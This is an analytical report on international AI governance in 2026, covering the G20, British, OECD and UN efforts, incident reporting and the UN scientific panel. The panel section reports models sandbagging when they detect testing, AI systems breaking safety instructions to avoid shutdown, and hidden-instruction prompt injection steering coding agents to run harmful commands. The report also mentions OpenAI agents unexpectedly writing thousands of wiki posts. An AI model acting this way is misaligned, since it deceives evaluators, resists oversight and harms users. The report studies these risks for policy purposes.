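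The innovation statement of the G20 (2026) has six parts, on innovation policy, AI in public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The main supporting document is the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a list of 24 aims. Most of them concern research funding, faster approvals and help for companies that want to bring inventions to market. The passages on regulation are short:

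- Governments should apply the existing rules for each sector, where appropriate.
- They should focus new regulation on problems that existing law cannot adequately address.
- They should consider what society loses when it delays a technology or gives it up.
- They should develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies".

The texts the ministers signed do not forbid a new regulator. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes members as backing rules against demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, but the texts do not make that distinction. The distinction resembles Huang's call in his speech for governments to "regulate practical and actual harm". The texts are more flexible, and a government that wants a new agency for frontier models could argue that these models present the kind of gap the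 principles allow for.

The negotiators reached agreement partly by including opposing positions in the statement. On copyright, for instance, some governments want AI developers to ask permission before they train on a creator's work, and others allow exceptions. The statement mentions both "prior and express consent" and "applicable limitations and exceptions", then leaves the question to each member's legal process, so China and the European Union could both sign without changing their laws.

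The ministers' statement leaves out the frontier risks entirely, with no mention of dangerous capabilities, loss of human control, reports of serious incidents or testing before release. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage about using AI to compare product test data between trading partners. The G7 leaders said little about frontier AI in their Évian statement, but they had at least asked their cyber experts to share more information about the models.

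The ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". This is reasonable for choosing a translation tool, but it doesn't help with a model that can find flaws in other people's software, because a model that satisfies its customer may be used to attack a hospital in another country.

The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a three-paragraph pledge for companies, with a blank for the company's name. The company promises to invest voluntarily in training and retraining workers, and to "seek to expand hiring opportunities". It doesn't commit to a sum of money or a deadline, doesn't have to report what it has done, and promises nothing about the safety of its products. The accompanying G20 objectives list nine aims for AI skills, from apprenticeships to better-trained teachers. These could do workers a lot of good, but they only cover how frontier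 developers employ and train people, not how safely they develop AI.

### The American case against new oversight bodies

Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would urge members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Washington objected to bodies that might write safety rules and, as Stan notes, did not offer a rival set of its own.

The United States argues from experience with older technologies. Kratsios said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". A medicines regulator, for example, already understands the consequences of a wrong diagnosis and has inspectors and penalties. A new AI agency would have to acquire that knowledge, and its rules might duplicate or contradict the regulator's. The Carolina Principles likewise credit existing frameworks with "domain expertise, enforcement tools,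 and contextual understanding of risks".

Delaying AI can also do harm. If a new approval process keeps a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals for two years, no accident report will record the harm to patients it would have helped. Musk told the meeting that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20% to 30%, according to a Wall Street Journal account that TechRepublic cites. The exact figure is speculative, but the case against excessive caution doesn't depend on it.

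This case is persuasive for AI products in a particular industry, but much less so for a general-purpose model before anyone has decided how to use it. The medicines regulator has no authority over a system that writes software, and the bank regulator sees only the banks that use it. TechRepublic argues that the Chapel Hill approach leaves the burden with existing agencies that are ill-equipped for autonomous systems. A regulator that waited for actual harm would also not act on loss of control until the first serious case, when it might be too late to correct the mistake.

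Other members had doubts even as they signed. Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, raised the vulnerabilities that rogue AI models had exposed and said "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries". The EU's AI Act was already in force, and the statement did not require the EU to weaken it.

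That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability. The ministers, who were meeting in Asheville, also in North Carolina, supported investment in AI but called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. The clearest warning of the week came from a multilateral body with a permanent staff, which was awkward for the American case. But the Board already existed, so the episode supports using established institutions at least as much as creating one for AI.

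Washington's stated objection was to new bodies, so a government could still give more of the work to an organisation that the United States already belongs to. American policy may also not be entirely settled. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead while it dealt with its own divisions.

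### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026 and will hold it through 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use it to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, what he wanted from the agreement. He calls it the Manchester Compact, and it is unrelated to the companies' pledge from Chapel Hill.

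The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

1. Human control. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Openness about risk. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent checks. Outside experts should be able to examine whether developers are managing the risks.
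4. Public benefit. Developers should build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's argument rests on the possibility that AI will soon improve itself without human direction, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister read from a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

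He also pointed to recent cyberattacks. British organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government suspected that someone had used AI tools to attack the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, but the investigation was unfinished. These attacks are evidence of misuse and have little bearing on whether an AI system might escape control, so the case for urgency on self-improvement depends mainly on the institute's judgement.

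Burnham's four points are much closer to the problems of frontier AI than anything in the Chapel Hill texts, but some are more demanding than others. Every government can endorse human control and public benefit in general terms, and the Toronto analysts would probably find that every government had kept its word. Incident reporting and independent checks leave less room for interpretation, because they require a developer to file reports and admit the experts. Burnham told the committee that the experts could potentially work inside the AI laboratories, but the official announcement does not include that suggestion.

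Much therefore depends on how "independent checks" are defined. Burnham's office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish proposals for new international standards before the Miami meeting, and he offered other countries the institute's help. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. Those standards could list tests whose results outsiders can compare, or they could let each developer decide when it has passed, as the companies' frameworks from Seoul do.

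The main objection is political. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the research institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control but needs both the United States and China on board. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but its parent company is American. A British law could cover some of what foreign developers do in Britain, but it could not send inspectors into laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

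Each power has its own reasons to hesitate. Washington can quote the Chapel Hill wording on national sovereignty, which British ministers accepted only three months before Burnham's announcement. American officials have also preferred voluntary testing to licences. Beijing might agree to human control as a principle but refuse to let foreign experts examine Chinese models. The fourth guardrail could also be a problem, because several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and a company that does so cannot choose its users or take the model back.

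The companies may be more willing than the governments, at least in conversation. Burnham told the committee that people in the leading laboratories were worried about the pace and thought intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the member of parliament who published the transcript, was less sure, and asked whether they would accept such principles when Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence from METR, an outside evaluator. According to METR, Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. An international rule on openness would have to specify who may see such information, because publishing everything could speed up the race.

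The British government was also struggling in October to agree on how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). It has decided to seek international agreement before introducing an AI law of its own, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. That order makes some sense, since a strict national law might drive developers elsewhere. But it means Burnham will be asking other leaders to accept independent checks that Britain does not yet require by law.

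The Miami summit should give an early indication of how far Burnham can go. The leaders could repeat the Chapel Hill language unchanged, or they could add a sentence on human control for Britain to build on. If Washington or Beijing refuses to go further in 2027, Burnham could still assemble a smaller group of willing countries. Its members could adopt a common form for reporting incidents and share the cost of testing, much as the existing network of AI security institutes might. The group would still have no authority over most frontier developers. South Korea is due to take over the G20 presidency in 2028.

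## What can the OECD add, and what limits it?

Unlike the G7, the G20 and the AI summits, the OECD has permanent staff to follow up on what governments agree. Its 38 members are mostly rich democracies, and the United States has belonged since the organisation began in 1961. The OECD can't fine a company or penalise a government that ignores its advice on AI. It influences policy by getting governments to use the same definitions, supply comparable information and examine one another's policies.

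### How the OECD works without enforcement

Most OECD work starts in committees of officials from the member governments. The staff, called the Secretariat, prepare the papers and bring in outside experts. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities helped draft a set of AI principles. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy then proposed a text, and ministers adopted it as a Recommendation in May 2019. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as the first intergovernmental document on AI.

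The Recommendation sets out five principles for AI systems and the people responsible for them, covering benefits to society, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments on how to support good uses of AI, for instance by paying for research, training workers and cooperating across borders.

The OECD's definition of AI has probably had more practical effect than the principles. Under it, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both use nearly the same words. A common definition helps a company that sells one product in several markets, because otherwise the product might count as AI in one country but not another. The OECD had no power to impose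 its wording on the EU, but European lawmakers chose to borrow it, and the EU can fine companies that break the resulting law.

Soft law is also easier to update than a treaty. OECD members changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots had made general-purpose AI a public concern. Under the revised principles, there should be ways, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything the G20's ministers accepted at Chapel Hill.

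The OECD also collects national AI policies in a public database and examines some countries in depth. In a peer review, the Secretariat and officials from other countries study one government's policies, question the people responsible and publish their conclusions. In 2024 the OECD published reviews of AI policy in Germany and in Egypt, which is not a member. The only penalty for a poor review is embarrassment, so peer review works best on governments that care about their reputation with other governments.

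### The principles' adherents and the Global Partnership on AI

All 38 OECD members and eight non-members have adhered to the Recommendation, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. The non-members include Argentina, Brazil and Singapore. China endorsed much the same principles through the G20 in 2019 but has not adhered to the OECD's own text.

The Global Partnership on AI lets some countries outside the OECD take part in its work on AI. From the start, the OECD housed the Partnership's secretariat, and the Partnership's members shared a commitment to the Recommendation, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* explains. Separate expert centres in Montreal and Paris ran many of the Partnership's projects. At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, the two organisations agreed to combine their work on AI under the Partnership's name. OECD members and the Partnership's other members now take part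 as equals.

The merger gave the Partnership a more secure home, and India gained an equal place in OECD work on AI without joining the OECD. China belongs to neither body. According to an OECD account of a ministerial meeting, members' priorities for the combined programme now include better tracking of national policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, and analysis of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Members also want more companies to report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code.

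### How the Hiroshima code became a questionnaire

The G7's code of conduct is the most complete example so far of a leaders' forum passing its work on AI to a standing organisation. The G7 published it in October 2023, with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, ranging from testing for risks to labelling AI-generated content. Companies could promise to follow the code, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

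In March 2024, G7 digital ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, promised to monitor how companies applied the code. The G7 then called on the OECD to develop a way to do this, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The pilot dates in the table come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group.

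| Date | What happened | G7 host |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The G7 published the code | Japan |
| March 2024 | G7 ministers promised monitoring, with help from the OECD | Italy |
| July to September 2024 | The OECD tried out a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries | Italy |
| February 2025 | The OECD launched the reporting framework at the Paris AI summit | Canada |
| Spring 2025 | The OECD published the first 19 reports | Canada |
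| May 2026 | The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris | France |

The work therefore continued under four G7 presidencies, although the leaders did not mention it at Évian in June 2026. The OECD's staff could keep collecting reports without new instructions from the leaders.

The original Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that organisations could answer at any length and describe one model or the whole company.

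Version 2.0 of the reporting framework has more boxes to tick and shows which questions suit model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. The OECD (2026) tested it with organisations from seven countries and designed it partly to attract smaller businesses. Microsoft, which also files reports, belonged to the informal task force that developed it, according to IT Brief Australia. Companies' advice is useful because they know which questions they can answer, but they also have an interest in keeping the questions easy.

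Governments promised at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The OECD's new questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, asks each organisation how it decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", and cites the Seoul companies' commitments as one way to answer. Two other items come from commitments that companies made in New Delhi, on testing models in under-represented languages and publishing data about how people use AI. The OECD has thus brought several summit promises into one regular report, but it has not set a shared threshold, because each company still describes its own.

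### One clause and two companies' answers

The fourth action in the Hiroshima code is for developers to work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with one another, governments, civil society and academics. The OECD turned this into several questions, including whether and how an organisation shares information about incidents with relevant outsiders, "as appropriate", and whether it reports such information publicly.

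Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly referred readers to a section of the company's website. The only specific fact it added was that Anthropic, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

OpenAI gave a longer answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It said it shares information when appropriate and listed four channels: direct contact with customers, partners or researchers; legally required disclosures; public posts about incidents with a broader impact; and voluntary projects such as sharing test results. It also said it weighs openness against security and confidentiality.

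Neither company gave an example of an incident, a count of incidents or a deadline for reporting one, and the question didn't ask for these details. A reader could learn that both companies had ways to share information, but not whether they had used them when something went wrong.

Outside researchers could not fill the gap either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, looked for evidence in late 2025. Its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement that Anthropic had mentioned, which OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed. The agreement covers flaws in safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the agreement was used, and found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

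The questions about incidents in Version 2.0 are more useful because the answers are easier to compare and can now include a plain "No". An organisation must state whether it receives reports from outsiders, shares them, does both or does neither. For each of 12 groups, including public authorities, independent auditors and the media, it marks whether the group has access to its reporting channels always or only when relevant. It must also describe the kind of information it shares. But a company could still answer all these questions without disclosing any incidents.

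### Who has filed

By 19 November 2026, the date of the latest entry, the OECD register contained 60 reports. Organisations had filed 25 under the first version and 35 under the second. At least 15 had filed under both, so the reports come from about 45 organisations.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both rounds, and Google filed in the first. Amazon filed in October 2025 and pledged to complete version 2.0, as did Mistral AI, but neither had a report under the new version by 19 November. There are no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

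Much of the recent growth has little to do with frontier AI. The filers include the Paris public transport operator, a marketplace for freelance workers and a preparatory school in South Korea. Their reports may help customers, parents or other small organisations, but they do not cover the development of the most powerful models. Readers can therefore learn less about frontier risks from the framework than a count of 60 would suggest.

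Which country hosts the G7 also seems to affect who takes part. No French organisation filed in the first round, but ten did after the OECD launched the update in Paris during France's G7 presidency. The G7 can evidently still help the OECD by recruiting participants.

### What the reports are worth

Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found benefits for the organisations that filed. Preparing a report could make departments agree on who was responsible for a risk, and the report gave business customers something to read before they chose a supplier.

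The reports were less useful for holding companies to account. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and many did not distinguish current practices from plans. Thirteen reports covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a model, so two developers' reports may be hard to compare.

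Report length was a poor indicator of a company's size or importance. In the list of filers compiled by Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's report runs to 10 pages, OpenAI's to 30 and Microsoft's to 60. Some leading developers gave less detail in their answers than smaller firms because they linked to documents they had already published. Linking saves work, but if the company later changes the page, nobody can tell what the original answer was.

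Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the early reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and were more positive. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole, according to the OECD (2025) summary. This may well be true, but the evidence is the firms' own descriptions. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) noted that the answers varied widely and attributed part of the variation to the loose format. Version 2.0 should reduce that problem.

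The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under the first version, the Secretariat confirmed that each organisation came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had provided working links. The OECD stated in its rules that staff would not assess the substance of the answers. The current register carries a similar warning that the OECD does not review or verify reports before publishing them.

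Organisations that complete the process still receive public recognition under the "HAIP Brand". Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) object in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that a company could earn the same recognition as a careful one even if it submitted false information or described poor practices. The OECD explains that the brand is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the logo may not know that.

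They propose two remedies. Governments could require developers to file reports, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. A council of officials and outside experts could review the reports and recommend improvements. These measures would give the framework some force without making the OECD a regulator. But the council would need access to internal records, because a false report can look as convincing as a true one.

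Stricter assessment might discourage companies from taking part. Bogen and colleagues recount that when University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 organisations that had filed reports, they met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports. Because filing is voluntary, the companies with most to hide can stay away. Compulsory filing would prevent this in the countries that adopted it.

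### A common format for AI incidents

The OECD's separate work on incidents could eventually produce better evidence than company questionnaires. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm to people's health or rights, to critical infrastructure, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. The distinction lets investigators record near misses, as they do in aviation.

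In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format for AI incidents with 29 criteria, including what happened, which system was involved, how severe the harm was and whom it affected. If two countries used the format, their officials could see whether the same model had failed in both. The OECD also runs a public monitor that finds incidents through news reports, so it misses failures that a developer notices during testing and keeps to itself.

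Governments so far appear to use the OECD's reporting format mainly as a reference. In its September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission aimed for consistency with the format, but the EU has its own reporting template and legal duties. The format does not require companies to report anything, and it does not specify whom a government should contact in an emergency.

A shared definition of near misses would help with episodes like the one in which OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. In September 2026 the company acknowledged that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the episode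 fitted neither category well. Officials could perhaps have recorded it as a hazard under the OECD's definition, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report it to them.

### American membership and Chinese absence

American membership is one of the OECD's main advantages for work on frontier AI. Most of the leading developers are American, and several already answer the OECD's questionnaire. The first Trump administration supported the 2019 principles, and the second administration's objection to new AI institutions does not apply to the OECD.

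The United States belongs to the OECD but could still refuse to support a stronger system, either by blocking a new recommendation or by withholding money. Members fund the core budget largely according to the size of their economies, but many programmes depend on voluntary contributions. A programme that interests only a few governments may therefore lose its staff when one of them changes its priorities.

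Private funding is a separate problem. The Montreal centre that supports the Global Partnership published *Aiming for AI Interoperability* with funding from Google's charitable arm. Its authors declared no conflict of interest, and the funding is not evidence that Google influenced them. But a body judging Google's safety reports would be more credible if it didn't need Google's money.

China's absence is harder to remedy. According to Bogen and colleagues, the original rules allowed filings from organisations in OECD members, Global Partnership members and countries that adhere to the Recommendation. China, one of the two leading AI powers, was in none of these groups, so its developers could not have filed even if they had wanted to.

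The OECD is also seen as a rich countries' club, and the register does little to change that. None of the 60 reports comes from Africa or Latin America, and both reports from India come from the technology company Infosys. The G7 has tried to widen support for the Hiroshima process through a Friends Group, which has 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. Its members support the principles, but most had no direct part in the code, which the G7 governments and the EU wrote.

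Defenders of the OECD can reply that a country doesn't have to be a member to take part in a programme. Brazil and Singapore adhere to the AI principles, India works through the Global Partnership, and the OECD has reviewed Egypt's AI policy. China has also cooperated when it saw a benefit. Four of its provinces and cities took part in the OECD's 2018 tests of school pupils, and China has joined some of the OECD's tax work.

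China could therefore adhere to the AI Recommendation without becoming an OECD member, and under the original rules doing so would have made its companies eligible to file. The Chinese government has already accepted similar principles in the G20, so the wording may not be the main obstacle. It might be less willing to have its companies answer a questionnaire based on a G7 code that China had no say in, especially while it is building its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

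## What can the United Nations add, and what limits it?

The United Nations includes China, the United States, India and almost every country outside the OECD. Each of its 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, whether or not it has trained an AI model. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue, but neither can make rules. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

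### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of outside experts, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, how the world should govern AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. They described it as a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point. Its seven recommendations included a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. Governments soon took up two others, an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) recounts.

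That same month the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create both bodies. They left the details to later negotiations, where they argued about how much influence governments should have over the scientists. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the panel.

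An early draft proposed an expert committee and an advisory committee, and let the Secretary-General appoint the expert committee's chairs. The business group ICC (2025) welcomed that draft's rules on conflicts of interest. The final text sets up a single panel whose members elect their own chairs, which gives the scientists more distance from the UN's leadership.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have forced a vote, as it did that day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' summary of the meeting, quotes the European Union's speaker as saying the consensus "sends a strong signal to the world". Six months later, the United States demanded a vote on the AI panel's members.

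### What the resolution creates and what it withholds

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They can also publish shorter briefs if they see a need.

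The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It takes place alongside existing UN meetings to save money and travel. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

The Assembly gave neither body power over developers. The panel can't demand a company's test results, and the Dialogue can't require a government to regulate. Neither has its own budget. UN staff must support both "within existing resources", and anything more depends on voluntary contributions, which must be public under the resolution.

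Both bodies must exclude military AI from their work. That is a large gap, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to armies as well as to hospitals and criminals. The panel can study whether AI would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, for example, but it considers the military side of that question outside its mandate. Neither UN body could properly have examined the American fear that foreign military intelligence services would exploit Anthropic's newest models.

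The two bodies are also not permanent. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has settled the arrangements for only one more Dialogue. Specialists raised this imbalance in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues.

### How the Assembly chose the panel, and why the United States objected

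There were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places on the UN's AI panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Guterres then proposed a list of members for the General Assembly to appoint. The resolution allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, and excluded UN staff.

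The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the other members include experts from Iran, Russia, Israel and Burkina Faso. According to the United Nations' FAQ, the members elected two co-chairs on 3 March 2026. They are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

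The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel on AI on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) called the support overwhelming, although the other 72 member states recorded no vote.

In a speech reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection is wrong about the resolution itself, because the panel can't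 regulate anything. It makes more sense as a worry that governments might ask for shared rules once they accept a shared account of the dangers.

Ukraine's representative supported the panel but complained that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank.

The co-chairs decided to make no policy recommendations, as the resolution requires. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Keeping evidence separate from recommendations is sensible but hard to do. In its report, the panel calls structured talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for holding them. An American official who already suspected the UN of overreach could easily read that as a recommendation.

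### What the panel found

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first full report in 2027. The main warning in the UN's announcement of the preliminary report is that safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026).

The evidence on capabilities comes mostly from tests and from the software industry:

- The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.
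- The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.
- AI agents outperform human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours, although their success rates fall on eight-hour tasks.
- Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With the help of advanced models, they fixed 423 in April 2026.

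The safeguards look much weaker. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and the tests are becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers, or it may detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform worse. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers could also make popular coding agents carry out harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in the documents or code the agents were reading.

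The panel describes both a lack of reliable control methods and an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need good evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. More than 40 types of governance instrument already exist, from laws to company codes, but the panel found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

One of its findings shows why a global panel is useful for safety. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Testers who work mainly in English might never notice a weakness that a user in East Africa discovers, but an attacker anywhere can use it by typing a request in the same language.

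Much of the rest had already been published, some of it in Bengio's other report. The UN version matters because experts from rival states reached what they call a broad consensus, including on the possibility that people could lose control of AI. These experts do not speak for their governments, so Beijing and Washington can still reject any of the report's findings.

The findings also go out of date quickly. The panel had used METR's measurements of software tasks, and by November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An annual report can't keep up with that, but the panel can issue its shorter briefs at any time. Its first suggested subjects include child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments. A brief on loss of control would be more useful for governing frontier AI.

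### Doubts about the panel's independence

Within a week of the report's publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They consider this question more basic than any of the findings, because the panel's value comes from its independence.

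Some members of the UN's AI panel have close ties to the industry. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies Joëlle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Jian Wang, one of the Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. These members add to the panel's knowledge of how companies build and test their models, but they are assessing a technology that their present or former employers sell.

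All members had to disclose their conflicts of interest as candidates and must keep doing so while they serve. Nothing in the resolution gives the public access to those disclosures, although it does require donations to be public. Publishing the disclosures would be easy and would answer part of the criticism.

The panel's independence from the UN is also open to question. A UN office coordinates the panel's secretariat and raises its money, and staff from the ITU and UNESCO served as rapporteurs for the report. The panel writes that it "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. This is an assumption rather than a finding, and the United States rejects it.

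The report came out before the criticism but contains a partial answer to it. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The staff who helped with editing and drafting work for the UN University but answer to the panel on matters of substance. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, none of which is a frontier developer. These are reasonable protections against direct orders, but they do less about experts who share their employers' outlook.

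On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative urged the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures. Such procedures matter because the panel worked so fast. It delivered its report about three months after its first meeting, following one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of assessments, which allows extensive review of the drafts, according to the CFR article. The AI panel left its wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. A report on AI that took six years would be of little use, but the panel could open a draft of the 2027 report to comment without losing more than a few weeks.

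Other critics object to the content. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the panel obscures people's role in AI's harms. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, similarly argue that both new bodies discussed harms and the concentration of power but seldom identified which companies or governments were responsible. This may be partly because 40 experts from 37 countries can agree more easily that control methods are inadequate than on whom to blame.

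### The first Global Dialogue

All 193 member states could attend the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. Bengio and Ressa's scientific panel presented its report, including its warnings, directly to the governments.

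The United States took part only at working level, and its low profile was clear to everyone. But Aneja and Gupta go slightly too far when they write of the "absence of the United States", because Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, gave a speech about economic growth and the adoption of AI.

Before the meeting, the organisers spent six months consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the rankings are not based on a representative sample of world opinion, but they do show what governments are likely to ask for when every country has an equal voice.

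The two priorities overlap more than the rankings suggest. A country without skilled testers can't check whether a foreign model is safe in local languages, so training testers would serve both priorities. But a government could instead spend the money on computing power and wider use of AI, and leave safety until later. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access is always desirable.

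In their summary, the co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
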